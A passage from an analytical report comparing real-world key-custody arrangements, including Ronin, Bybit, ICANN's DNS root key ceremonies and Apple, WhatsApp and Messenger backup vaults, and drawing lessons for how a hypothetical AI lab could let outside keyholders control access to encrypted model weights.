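Ronin's records were still better than Multichain's in one respect: each validator signed separately, so the company could match the signatures on the false withdrawals to five particular validators. This is a reason for the lab to prefer separate signed approvals to a joint signature, or to keep a record of both. After an unexplained unlocking, the university could then prove that it hadn't approved the unlocking, or learn that somebody had used its key.

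Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight on the day it discovered the theft. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck while catching up. With a threshold of eight, the failure of two validators can halt every withdrawal. The lab would face the same trade-off if it moved from three of five to four of five. The executives would then need two outsiders instead of one, but losing any two shares would make the key unrecoverable.

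By April the network required ten of eleven validators, according to cryptonewz (2022). The article quotes Sky Mavis's co-founder Aleksander Larsen as saying that the company's gradual approach to decentralisation had made it vulnerable. Ronin's *Back to Building*, which sets out the lessons from the attack, says the company planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. The company also replaced its own old validators and planned to require human involvement for very large withdrawals.

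Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause. A larger number makes an attack harder if separate organisations run the machines. But Multichain already had 21 nodes, and its failure the following year showed that a large number alone can give little protection. Ronin's nine validators would have been enough to stop the attack if no system at Sky Mavis could have produced the DAO's signature.

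It is also unclear who had to agree to the new threshold. The announcement says that "we" increased it and mentions no vote by the other validators. If Sky Mavis could do this alone within hours, which was useful in an emergency, it could presumably have lowered the threshold just as quickly. The company later planned a control panel that would have given validators a more formal role, letting them approve large transactions and the addition or removal of other validators.

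### Bybit's altered approval screen

The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in ether on 21 February 2025, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when Binance lost $6.3 billion, according to Cedar News' *Circle and Trump-linked crypto firm hit with court freeze order* (2026).

Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required several people's signatures. The wallet was an Ethereum program with two parts. The first part had a permanent address, held the money, and stored a reference to the second, which contained the rules, including the signature check. Changing that reference lets the owners repair or improve the wallet's rules while its address and balance stay the same. The change requires the same signatures as a payment.

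The signers, including Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, thought they were approving a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets, and their screens showed the correct address. But the request they signed replaced the sending wallet's rules with the attackers' own, which let the attackers empty it without any more signatures.

The screens belonged to a web application run by Safe, which also supplied the wallet's design. Sygnia, a security firm hired by Bybit, found that attackers had altered the application's code to target Bybit's wallet, and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Safe said the attackers had got in through the computer of one of its developers.

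The quorum for changing the rules worked as designed. Enough of the real keyholders approved the change with their own keys, but they didn't know they were changing the rules. Adding more signers would have achieved little if they had all relied on the same application, because they would all have seen the same false description.

The keyholders' signing devices kept the keys out of the attackers' reach. But such devices often display a complicated request as a string of code, and a person who has approved hundreds of ordinary transfers after reading a clear web page will probably trust the page over the code.

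Outside attackers deceived Bybit's signers, including its chief executive, so the case isn't evidence that an exchange's leaders can deceive their fellow signers. Bybit's leaders didn't control Safe's software. The lab's outside signers would be worse off if the lab's own infrastructure team supplied their approval screen, because the executives could have it altered without breaking into anything.

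Each of the lab's outsiders could instead read requests with software from a different supplier, on a device that the lab doesn't manage. The software would have to interpret the request from the data awaiting signature, because the lab's description could be false. It should also make a change of rules look very different from an ordinary unlocking. The lab could help by using a few fixed request types, such as "release the data key for this model to these machines". Even a keyholder who can't read code would then have reason to suspect any other request.

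Before the attack, an outsider who knew which application Bybit's signers used could have seen the basic weakness, which was that they all depended on one company's website. The attack itself was harder to spot. Sygnia found a copy of the altered code in a public web archive, dated two days before the theft, so anyone who compared the site with the genuine code in those two days could have raised the alarm. The attackers removed their code two minutes after the false transaction went through.

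The rule change was also public as soon as it took effect, but by then the attackers controlled the wallet. A mandatory delay between approving the change and applying it would have given people time to read the new rules while the old ones still protected the money.

Stolen money can sometimes be frozen, but a lab cannot block the use of a stolen copy of its weights. Within hours of the Binance theft, Circle and Tether, which issue dollar-linked tokens, froze more than $2 billion, according to Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*. They were able to do this because they can block any address from using their tokens.

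## The DNS root key: changing keys and holders in public

Customers of Multichain and Ronin learned how those companies actually administered their quorums only after the money was gone. The people who manage the internet's root key replace keys, hardware and keyholders on camera and publish the recordings. They can also use the key without their outside keyholders in the room, as they did in 2020.

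### What the root key does

The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory. When someone types a web address, a program called a resolver, often run by an internet provider, finds the right server. It starts from the root zone, a file that lists the servers for each ending, such as .com or .nl. The servers for that ending direct it to the servers for the particular name.

In the original DNS, resolvers could not reliably recognise a forged answer. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, add digital signatures. Davies's *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* (2020), a talk by the head of the organisation that operates the root key, explains how the signatures fit together. Each level of the directory certifies the key of the level below, so a resolver can check an answer by following the signatures up to the root. No higher level can certify the root's key, so each resolver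 stores a copy of its public half, called the trust anchor.

The root has two keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs its contents with a working key that it changes regularly. The root key, officially the key signing key, or KSK, signs only the list of the root's keys, including Verisign's. Someone who could secretly use the root key could endorse a false working key, use it to sign a false root zone, and misdirect the users of any resolver that received it.

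ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the key under contract, using ICANN's staff and buildings, according to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). PTI is therefore the operator, and ICANN's executives and board are the leadership. PTI publishes much of its documentation under the name IANA, which refers to the coordinating functions it performs.

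### Two sites and seven deposit boxes

ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The HSMs erase their contents if someone tries to open them. Any three of seven smart cards can activate each HSM. Each card belongs to a different outsider, whom ICANN calls a trusted community representative. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires these representatives to come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

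The cards stay at the site, in small deposit boxes inside a safe. Each representative takes home the mechanical key to one box. At least seven people have to cooperate to activate an HSM.

| Barrier | Who opens it |
|---|---|
| Room containing the safes | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together |
| The two safes, one for HSMs and one for cards | Two safe controllers, one for each safe |
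| The HSM | Three of the seven representatives |

PTI puts the chance of finding a dishonest group that could pass all these barriers at less than one in a million, assuming that each person independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest. On the same assumption, the chance that at least three of seven representatives are dishonest is about 0.4%, or one in 270. The rest of the protection comes from the four people who open the room and the safes, and they generally work for PTI or ICANN. If all four would follow an order from the same executive, such an order would raise the chance of passing all the barriers from less than one in a million to about one in 270.

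Even that figure assumes that nobody opens a deposit box without its key. PTI's policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate its HSMs. The smart cards can have a PIN, but the policy sets the same PIN for every card and publishes it, so the PIN does not tie a card to its owner. The operator's building therefore holds the HSMs and all the cards, while the outsiders hold only the keys to the deposit boxes.

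Davies's *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) states that the priority is to guard against "undetected access", because ICANN can replace the root key if it detects a break-in. PTI's policy also calls undetected theft or use of the key "completely unacceptable". Under IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan v3.7*, suspicion is enough to start a replacement. A metal door that a locksmith can break is therefore adequate if nobody can break it without being detected. The safes have seismic sensors, and the HSMs and backups in them are kept in signed, numbered bags that show if someone has opened them.

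### What a ceremony leaves behind

About four times a year, representatives and staff meet at one of the sites for a "ceremony". They activate an HSM and have it sign the working keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. A published script lists every step, and staff record any departure from it as an exception. People watching can interrupt if something worries them.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) shows what an outsider can examine after a ceremony. IANA posted the proposed and annotated scripts, footage from three audit cameras, and the logs of the signing computer and the HSM. It also posted the signing computer's operating system with a digital fingerprint, so a programmer can inspect the same software and check that the file matches the fingerprint. The lab's outside keyholders would learn far more from records like these than from a statement that "two employees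 approved access".

A video of a ceremony cannot prove that nobody held another in secret. In the months between ceremonies, outsiders depend on the sensors, access logs, sealed bags and auditors. Ceremonies normally alternate between the two sites, so a representative may not see the inside of a particular safe for six months. Davies raised this problem when considering whether to build more sites. With more sites, each would sit unused for longer, which would give an intruder more time.

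Changes of keyholder also appear on the public agenda. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the replacement of five card-holding representatives between November 2023 and November 2025. It also lists two replacements among the recovery shareholders, a separate group of seven outsiders. Any five of them can help rebuild the key's protection using backups. PTI asks each shareholder once a year to prove that they still have their share. The hypothetical lab could adopt that check with little effort, and it would reveal a dead or missing keyholder before an emergency.

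PTI's own security staff maintain the lists of representatives and organise the handovers. An operator in that position could fill seats with friends, but here anyone can see that a seat has a new holder and ask who that person works for.

### Replacing the root key

The current key, KSK-2024, took almost two and a half years to go from creation to use. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives most of the dates, and the ceremony list gives the rest.

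| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | PTI generates KSK-2024 |
| 17 July 2024 | Staff import it at the second site |
| 11 January 2025 | The root zone begins to list the new key, while the old one still signs |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 takes over the signing |
| 11 January 2027 (planned) | PTI revokes the old key, KSK-2017 |
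| 22 March 2027 (planned) | The root zone stops listing the old key |
| 29 April 2027 (planned) | PTI deletes the old key |

A new key has to reach both sites before it may appear in the root zone. Staff put encrypted copies on backup devices, seal these in numbered bags at the ceremony and carry them to the other site. If they lose track of a device on the way, PTI's policy treats the key as compromised and forbids its use. Nobody relies on the new key at this stage, so abandoning it would cause little disruption.

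Resolvers then have to start trusting the new key. *Trust Anchor Update* (StJohns, 2007), usually called RFC 5011, describes how they can do this automatically. When a resolver finds a new key in the root's list, it checks that a key it already trusts has signed the list, then starts a 30-day timer called the "add hold-down time". If the new key is still in the list when the timer expires, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors. If the resolver receives a validly signed list without the new key before then, it abandons the count.

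Suppose a thief copies the root key and uses it on 1 March to endorse a successor key that the thief controls. Resolvers following the rule would not trust the successor before 31 March. Until then, the thief would have to keep sending them the false list and stop them from seeing the genuine one. That gives ICANN a month in which somebody might notice and raise the alarm. The rule only delays trust in a new key, so the thief could still forge answers with the stolen one during that month.

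ICANN cannot shorten this delay, because the timer runs on resolvers that belong to other people. Any waiting period before a new keyholder can vote would also need to be outside the hypothetical lab's control. An administrator can set the clock forward if the timer runs on the lab's server. But if each outsider's own device refuses to recognise a new keyholder for 30 days, then to shorten the wait the lab would have to persuade the outsiders to change their devices.

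Software makers also distribute trust anchors in their ordinary updates, which reach resolvers faster. A false key would get through that way only if a maker accepted it, and it would spread widely only if several independent makers made the same mistake.

The publisher of a new key should wait longer than 30 days before signing with it. Resolvers don't all see the key on the day it is published, so their 30-day timers end at different times. Hardaker, in a draft on the timing of such changes, calls it an error to treat the publisher's wait and the resolvers' timers as equal. PTI waited 21 months. IANA's announcement of the key described most of this time as a standby period, during which the new key could have replaced the old one early in an emergency.

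### Machines that missed the change

PTI planned the first replacement of the root key for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because confusing reports from resolvers suggested that some were not ready. By July 2026, about 500 days after KSK-2024 was published, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trust anchors had the new key, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026).

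Four days after the October 2026 switch, ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems (JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports that one administrator's older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left e-mail undelivered. Another user reported a router whose firmware contained only the old key.

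Fully withdrawing trust from an old key is harder. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still listed the root's first key, which PTI had revoked in 2019. Anyone with a surviving copy of the private key might still be able to make some of those resolvers accept forged DNS records. As with old key shares, revocation is not enough, and PTI also has to destroy the private key at both sites.

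KSK-2023 was another key that never signed anything. PTI generated it on 27 April 2023 and imported it at the second site that July, but the manufacturer was about to end support for the HSMs, so the key would have stayed in use on unsupported devices. PTI therefore moved to HSMs from a different supplier and generated KSK-2024 on those.

IANA still lists KSK-2023, with the status "Abandoned", its creation date and a link to an attestation. A change of hardware gives an operator a good reason to create a spare wrapping key, and the hypothetical lab's outsiders would want an equally plain record of any such key.

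### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff were about to replace a safe's lock with a newer model. The display accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. The people in the room could not see what had failed, and at first they had to consider whether the controller had got the combination wrong.

A locksmith then drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off defences in the lock that made the work harder. Staff worried that the representatives would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late, and The Register (2020) reported that this was the first delay to a ceremony in ten years.

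Drilling the safe counts as a reconfiguration here because people used a recovery method to get past a control. It was also slow and loud, and it left a ruined lock. An administrator of a cloud key service can grant decryption permission far more quietly. If a lab kept its recovery device in such a safe, with sensors that reported to the university, the university would have most of a day's warning before anyone could touch the device.

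The work on the lock was part of an administrative ceremony, a lesser kind of event that doesn't use the HSMs. PTI already audited these ceremonies to the same standard as those that do, and invited representatives who were available. Davies said afterwards that PTI would revise them to be more transparent. Maintenance deserves that attention because it gives people a legitimate reason to open a safe when few outsiders are present.

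### April 2020: a ceremony with only staff in the room

The next ceremony was due on 23 April in Virginia. By March, the pandemic had made it doubtful that three representatives could get there. PTI needed new signatures by July, or resolvers that checked signatures would start to reject answers from the whole DNS.

ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options in order of preference:

- A. Hold the ceremony as planned.
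- B. Find a date when the three representatives living in the United States could attend.
- C. Hold it in California with local staff and none of the required representatives in the room.
- D. Suspend signing, and ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off their checks.

ICANN considered the last option very unlikely and thought it could destroy trust in DNSSEC. The operator was therefore under great pressure to proceed without the absent outsiders. An AI lab would face similar pressure if it could not reach its keyholders when it needed to load a model that many customers depended on.

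In late March, Davies told a public mailing list of DNS engineers that PTI was concentrating on the staff-only plan. Staff would use three representatives' cards, opening the boxes that held them either with keys the representatives sent in advance or by drilling. Myasoedov (2020) replied advising against this, saying that getting at the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

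The objection has force, because the representatives are valuable mainly for their ability to see what happens and refuse to take part. A staff member who holds a representative's key can open the box but has no independent reason to refuse. According to Davies, the representatives broadly supported what Sergey Myasoedov objected to, so the dispute was about the trust of people who had no vote.

ICANN went ahead, with the representatives' cooperation. Four of the seven representatives at the California site sent their credentials, one more set than the HSM required. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that these credentials were the keys to their deposit boxes. Each representative sent theirs to a different staff member in the Los Angeles area, so no single employee received enough to activate the HSM.

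ICANN had acknowledged in its minutes that the absence of outside witnesses might reduce trust, so it made the ceremony easier to watch. It announced in advance that only seven people would be in the room and that it would stream the event. The representatives joined a private video call where they could interrupt. An outside auditor supervised, and PTI published the usual recordings along with written answers to questions about the changes.

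This answer met part of the objection. The representatives could see their boxes being opened and could protest in front of an audience. But they were watching through ICANN's cameras, and they could no longer stop the ceremony by withholding their keys. That morning, PTI and ICANN employees could meet every in-person requirement by themselves.

### Nine months of signatures

The staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, so nobody would have to travel again that year. PTI kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign every three months.

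These signatures covered particular working keys for particular dates, and PTI's policy limits each signature to 21 days, so an insider could not use them to endorse a key of their own choosing. But they did reduce the outside representatives' influence. Normally the representatives can refuse to return after three months if something has gone wrong. After April 2020, PTI could keep the root running until the end of March 2021 without their help.

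The hypothetical lab's outsiders would give up more if they approved nine months of unlockings in advance, because a single unlocking is enough to copy the weights. If they had to approve them in advance, they could at least follow PTI's example and limit their approval to named models, machines and dates.

In December 2020, Pavez (2020), PTI's cryptographic key manager, announced that ICANN's board had approved the same arrangement for a second ceremony in February 2021, with seven local staff and signatures for another nine months. Together, the two ceremonies covered 18 months. Ordinary in-person ceremonies did not resume until 2022, according to Wessels and Arends.

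At Ronin, a temporary permission remained usable because everybody forgot it. ICANN's exception lasted much longer than the first plan suggested, but it remained publicly visible because the board had to vote to renew it and PTI then announced it.

### The operator's way round the quorum

ICANN had planned for this kind of arrangement before 2020. According to its minutes, the sites were "expressly designed" so that staff could hold ceremonies alone after a disaster. Some time before 2020, PTI had also drilled out the boxes of two representatives who had resigned. The three-of-seven rule therefore governed normal use, but in an emergency staff did not strictly need any outsiders.

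PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what to do when too few representatives can attend. Staff should first look for another date. If the signatures would expire before then, staff must film the event, make signed statements about it and drill any safe deposit boxes they cannot open with keys. If there is time, they should ask the representatives to send their keys so that staff need not drill. Once enough representatives can travel again, PTI issues new box keys. If neither site is accessible, staff may create a temporary root key in an HSM somewhere else.

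The operator also has a lot of influence over the rules. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives approves them. It changed them on 6 April 2020, 17 days before the ceremony and ten days before the board voted. ICANN described the committee as internal and noted that no rule required public comment. PTI's practice statement lets the committee decide whether an amendment is important enough to need notice, but it must publish every amendment.

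A hostile leadership could not easily repeat the events of April 2020 in secret. It would need help from the staff who open the room and the safes, and they would have to explain away the sensor alarms and the gaps in the logs. At the next ceremony, the representatives and the auditor would look at the boxes and the numbers on the bags. Discovery is therefore likely, but it could come months later, and much of the evidence passes through ICANN first.

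The use of the recovery path in 2020 was visible because many people outside the operator had reason to pay attention. PTI consulted the representatives, the auditor, Verisign, its suppliers and two technical mailing lists, and sent a notice to about 700 subscribers. Myasoedov could object four weeks before the event because Davies had published the plan.

The useful parts for the lab are the notice before an exception and the record after it, both sent to people the executives do not employ. An emergency procedure with these conditions is safer than an undocumented one, but it still gives the executives sole control on the day they use it.

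### Why the comparison has a limit

ICANN can allow such a route because it can replace a misused root key. Replacing it would be disruptive and take a lot of work, since millions of resolvers would need the new key and operators would have to install it on some of them by hand. But once resolvers stopped trusting the stolen key, it would be useless to the thief, whereas a readable copy of a model's weights stays useful whatever happens to the keys.

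A forged DNS signature also has to reach a victim's resolver to have any effect, so every use exposes evidence to someone else. An executive with a copy of the weights, by contrast, can run the model on private machines without exposing any. Because other people must accept a signature, they can also impose their own delay, as resolvers do with the 30-day rule. Nobody outside has to accept a decrypted file, so the device that releases the data key must enforce any waiting period for weights before the release.

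An AI lab that copied ICANN's arrangement unchanged would detect a secret unlocking fairly reliably, but perhaps six months late. To protect the weights themselves, the lab would have to make at least one outsider's approval technically necessary for recovery, even in an emergency. It could then lose access to the encrypted weights if too many outsiders became unreachable, a risk that ICANN was unwilling to take with the DNS. The internet cannot wait for a replacement root, but a lab can train another model, at great cost, so it may be better able to take this risk.

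## Apple and Meta: backup-key vaults built to exclude their own operator

In an emergency, ICANN's staff can use the root key without the outside representatives. Apple and Meta, by contrast, each built clusters of HSMs to protect their users' backups and planned to destroy the smart cards needed to change them, so that nobody, including the company, could alter a cluster once it was in use.

Both companies can still build a new cluster with a different key and direct users' phones to it. This is a form of re-keying that leaves the old key and its protections untouched.

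### Why a six-digit passcode needs a vault

Someone who loses their only phone has to recover their saved passwords with something they can remember, usually the phone's passcode. Krstić (2016), Apple's head of security engineering, explained in the talk *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* that if Apple encrypted the passwords with a key derived only from the passcode, its own staff could try every possible code. At a tenth of a second each, one computer could try all million six-digit codes in about 28 hours.

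Apple therefore makes HSMs check the passcode and count the wrong guesses. The phone encrypts the saved passwords with a strong random key. It puts that key in an "escrow record", along with data that lets an HSM check the passcode without learning it, and encrypts the record so that only one HSM cluster can open it. A user who later proves they know the passcode gets the key back. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, the cluster destroys the record after the tenth wrong guess, which gives an attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit code.

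Each cluster has five HSMs with the same private key, and each HSM keeps its own count of guesses. If they worked independently, Apple could disconnect them from one another and get 50 guesses instead of ten. A majority must therefore agree before each attempt. Any two groups of three of the five share at least one member, so at least one HSM in the majority has recorded the previous guess, however Apple divides the network.

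Unlike the quorum in the hypothetical lab, this majority vote only keeps the count accurate. Every HSM has the whole key and runs the same code for the same company, and none can reject a request as suspicious.

Meta's vault for WhatsApp works much the same way. The phone encrypts the chat history with a random key and stores the encrypted history with Google or Apple. The key goes to Meta's HSMs, protected by a password, as Meta's *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups* describes. WhatsApp's *Security of End-To-End Encrypted Backups* (2021) adds that the vault spans five data centres and can keep working if it loses two. Users who don't trust the vault can keep a 64-digit key themselves, which WhatsApp never sends to the HSMs.

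WhatsApp paid the security firm NCC Group to examine the design before its release. The resulting report, *End-to-End Encrypted Backups Security Assessment* (Doussot, Lacharité and Schorn, 2021), describes a further protection. Meta keeps the encrypted records on ordinary storage, where an administrator could replace a record with an older copy, perhaps one made before some wrong guesses. The HSMs can detect the replacement because they keep a fingerprint computed from all the current records.

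### What destroying the cards prevents

Apple's HSMs run software that Apple wrote, and they accept only versions signed with a particular key. Using that key required a quorum of smart cards. Three organisations within Apple kept the cards in sealed bags in separate safes.

Before Apple put the HSMs into service, members of all three organisations met and compared the serial numbers on the cards and bags. They stated that nobody had made other cards or opened the bags. Then they put the cards through a blender. Finally, they stated that nobody had used the cards to sign any other software for the HSMs, and that they knew of no other way to change the HSMs' software.

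Until that day, Apple's quorum had the usual weakness of an internal one, because all three organisations answered to the same chief executive. Afterwards, an order to change the software should fail even if every employee is willing to obey. This also protects users from future executives, whose intentions nobody could have judged when Apple built the cluster.

If the hypothetical lab built its vault this way, its executives could not enrol another insider, lower the threshold from three to two, or install firmware that miscounts approvals. Anyone who tried to force a change would risk losing the key. Apple says its cluster deletes the private key if anyone tries to alter the firmware or reach the key. Affected users then receive a message that their record is lost, and can enrol again.

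But the private key still exists after the cards are destroyed, and it remains until Apple retires the whole vault. Tait (2016) pointed this out in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access*, written during a debate about police access to encrypted phones. Tait called the vault a cryptographic backdoor that only its own unchangeable code can use. The vault's security therefore depends on the code that Apple loaded before it destroyed the cards. If that code contained a hidden way to release keys, destroying the cards would have made it permanent. The lab's outsiders would have to check the software before the cards were destroyed, because nobody could correct a problem found later.

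### The cost of a vault that nobody can repair

Doussot and colleagues reported that WhatsApp's HSMs cannot be updated, and WhatsApp replied that it was limiting its own access intentionally. If someone discovers a flaw in the software, even an honest mistake, the company can only replace the whole cluster. It cannot replace a single broken HSM either, because WhatsApp's design lets nobody add a device to a group already in service. A group of five that needs a majority therefore stops working when the third device fails. Google, by contrast, accepts firmware changes in its own vault and logs them.

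For most users, a deleted key is a small inconvenience, because their phone still has the passwords and can make a new record. It harms those who have just lost their phone and have nothing else to recover from.

An AI lab would be in a worse position, because if the vault deletes the only wrapping key for a model, the encrypted weights become useless. A technician with a grudge might be able to cause this by tampering with the devices. The lab could build a second vault in another city, but the outsiders would then have to watch both. The executives might also use the risk of deletion to argue for keeping an unencrypted copy, which would make the vault pointless.

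### What outsiders know about the ceremonies

The evidence that Apple destroyed its cards comes from Apple. Krstić described statements by the employees who carried the cards and mentioned no outside witness. These statements are some evidence, since a deception would probably have required people from several parts of the company to stay silent. But shredding the cards does not prove that nobody made a spare, just as erasing a key share does not prove that its holder kept no copy.

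Outsiders know more about WhatsApp's preparations. Three NCC Group consultants spent 35 working days on the system, mostly reading code, and reported 23 findings. WhatsApp had fixed 15 of them by the time the consultants retested the system before its release. It fixed the most serious one, a signing key of only 512 bits, which was short enough for an attacker to break and then impersonate the HSMs. It also fixed a flaw that left key material in a less protected place, which might have let someone bypass the HSMs entirely.

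Doussot and colleagues also read the plans for setting up the cluster and found that WhatsApp's internal instructions required a quorum of three of five cardholders, while the setup script still created a quorum of one. Running that script would have let one cardholder sign the HSMs' software until the end of the ceremony. Reading code rarely reveals which settings people will use during the ceremony, so an outsider needs to watch the settings being entered.

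The five participants would each build the software on their own computer and compare fingerprints, but the instructions had them compare after signing. The auditors also recommended comparing before signing. The team planned to erase the cards electronically, and the auditors suggested destroying them with a hammer, scissors or a shredder if there was any doubt that the erasure worked.

They recommended inviting participants from outside WhatsApp, filming the ceremony from several angles and publishing the scripts, logs and recordings. These recommendations drew partly on ICANN's root key ceremony. WhatsApp said it had followed the guidance "as appropriate", which does not establish whether any outsider attended.

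The audit also did not cover the HSM manufacturer's implementation, and an outside witness would not close that gap. Doussot and colleagues had to assume that the implementation had no flaw that could leak keys. The hypothetical lab would have to get someone to examine that layer as well, or trust the manufacturer as ICANN trusts its suppliers.

### Directing users to a new cluster

The 2016 debate also identified the route that remains open after the cards are destroyed, which is to replace the HSMs. *Apple's Cloud Key Vault* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a reply to Tait, written mostly by the researcher Michael Specter, which argued that Apple would have to replace the HSM to give the police access through the vault. Specter and his co-authors meant this as an objection to Tait, but an operator who wanted access for itself could likewise buy five new HSMs, load software that allows unlimited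 guesses, and direct phones to the new cluster.

The new cluster could not open existing records, because only the old HSMs have the private key for them. To create new records, the operator would need phones that still have the data. Most users' phones do, and if the app made the new record in the background, the user might not notice.

The phone therefore has to check which clusters are genuine. Apple builds a certificate for its HSMs into every iPhone, so a cluster that doesn't match the certificate should get no records. But Apple also writes the iPhone's software, so it can change the certificate in an update.

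Under WhatsApp's original, weaker plan, the phone would accept any HSM during registration that had a certificate from a WhatsApp signing key. Whoever controlled that key could have certified a fake HSM, and users could not have detected it. WhatsApp planned to destroy the signing key after setting up the HSMs, but the auditors received no documents about how it handled the key. As a result of the audit, WhatsApp put the HSMs' own public keys into the app.

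A replacement is still possible. Doussot and colleagues assume that WhatsApp's release process produces an app that trusts only properly prepared HSMs. Someone who controls the app could add a false key or record the password as the user types it. But WhatsApp had more than two billion users in 2021, and a researcher with a copy of the app can extract the keys and compare them with those in someone else's copy. Evidence of a change would therefore be on devices that Meta does not own and cannot search.

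Messenger does not have this protection. Meta wanted to add new clusters without waiting for users to update the app, so Messenger receives the public keys from the HSM service when it connects. Without another safeguard, Meta could send one person a false key, and nobody else would have a copy to compare.

### What a co-signature is worth

Meta's safeguard is a second signature from another company. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (May 2026) explains that the keys reach Messenger in a bundle signed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and counter-signed by Meta. Cloudflare also keeps a log of every bundle. If the app requires both signatures, neither company can introduce a cluster alone. Reconfiguration then needs a quorum of two, and Meta's executives have no authority over Cloudflare.

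Meta did not explain in the announcement what Cloudflare checks before it signs. The value of the signature depends on those checks, because a public key looks the same whether the private key is locked inside an HSM or stored on a laptop.

A related Cloudflare service shows how little an outside signer may need to examine. WhatsApp keeps a record of its users' public keys, and Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* signs each new version. Cloudflare first checks that the version number follows the last one, and that the fingerprint has the right length and has not appeared before. In a separate step, it verifies the mathematical proof that WhatsApp updated the record correctly. Anyone can repeat that verification with a free program.

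Checking the form of that record helps keep WhatsApp from showing different people different versions, because Cloudflare signs only one fingerprint for each version number. But none of these checks could reveal whether a key really belongs to the person named beside it. Similarly, a well-formed Messenger bundle could contain the key of a cluster that allows unlimited guesses.

Even if Cloudflare checks only the form of Messenger's bundles, Meta could not target one person without leaving an entry in another company's log. Meta expects to introduce new clusters no more than once every few years, so two entries in the same month ought to attract attention. But someone has to read the log, and Meta did not specify in the announcement who can. A false cluster introduced for everybody at the time of a planned replacement would produce a single entry that looked normal.

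Cloudflare's signature would mean much more if its staff witnessed the creation of each cluster. They could compare the software with code that outsiders had reviewed, watch the HSMs generate the key, record the public key themselves, and see the cards destroyed. Cloudflare would then sign a bundle only if it contained the public key they had recorded.

| What Meta might try | If Cloudflare checks the form and keeps a log | If Cloudflare also witnesses the cluster's creation |
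|---|---|---|
| Send one person a key that nobody else receives | The log has an extra entry | Cloudflare refuses to sign |
| Generate the key on an ordinary computer | Cloudflare signs | Cloudflare refuses to sign |
| Load software that allows unlimited guesses | Cloudflare signs | Cloudflare refuses if it has compared the software with the reviewed code |
| Release a version of Messenger that ignores the signatures | No protection | No protection |

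A witness can still miss a card that someone made before the witness arrived. Outsiders could hold some of the cards themselves instead of relying on what they see. If changing the software takes three of the five cards, they must be certain that at least three have been destroyed. If it takes all five, one honest outsider is enough, provided that person keeps a card from the moment it is made until they destroy it. The cryptocurrency Zcash used similar reasoning when it generated the public parameters for its cryptographic proofs, according to Doussot and colleagues. The process involved secret values that the participants then had to destroy. There were five main participants in different places, and the result was secure if at least one of them was honest.

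In addition to signatures, Meta has promised to publish proof that each new cluster was deployed securely, on the same page where it made the announcement. It says that any user can verify a deployment by following the audit steps in its current whitepaper. The 2021 version had no audit section. As of late May 2026, the page had no evidence for any cluster. Because the promise covers only new clusters, years may pass before anyone can judge how much Meta is willing to show.

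Infrequent replacement makes it practical for outsiders to watch each one. The university could send someone to a ceremony every three or four years and refuse to recognise a cluster created at any other time. It could not send someone every day to watch a key change, as some of AWS's do.

### What an AI lab would have to add

Apple and Meta do not own the millions of phones that use their vaults, and a new cluster stays empty until a phone sends it a record. The hypothetical lab, however, owns both the vault and the machines that receive the data key when a model loads, so its operator could wrap that key for a new vault at any legitimate unlocking, without needing anyone else's device.

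The outsiders could take over part of the phone's role. Each would use a device that the lab does not manage to store the public key of the vault they saw created, and would send approvals only to that vault. A replacement vault built in secret would then receive no approvals from them. But its software could release the data key to the executives without approvals, so the lab would also have to prevent the machines that load the model from passing that key on.

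For a hypothetical system of police access, Tait described another arrangement that would divide the key among vaults at several organisations. Each organisation would have its own permanent log and could veto requests. If the university and the agency each had such a vault, the executives could not replace the whole system by buying new hardware for their own building.

The lab will also need to move to new hardware eventually, and a vault that nobody can change will follow only the rules it had at the start. Its original software should therefore include a procedure for handing the wrapping key to a successor vault, and should require at least two of the outsiders to approve the successor's public key. With two approvals required, the executives could not complete the move with only the audit firm's help. The outsiders would need to see the old HSMs destroyed after the move, because the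 old vault could otherwise still unlock any copy of the data key wrapped for it.

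## Google's Cloud Key Vault: a log of every firmware change

Apple and Meta made their vaults impossible to update, but Google's engineers can still replace the firmware in the Cloud Key Vault, which Google built for the same purpose in 2018. An update erases the keys in the device and leaves an entry in a log that the person who made the update should not be able to alter.

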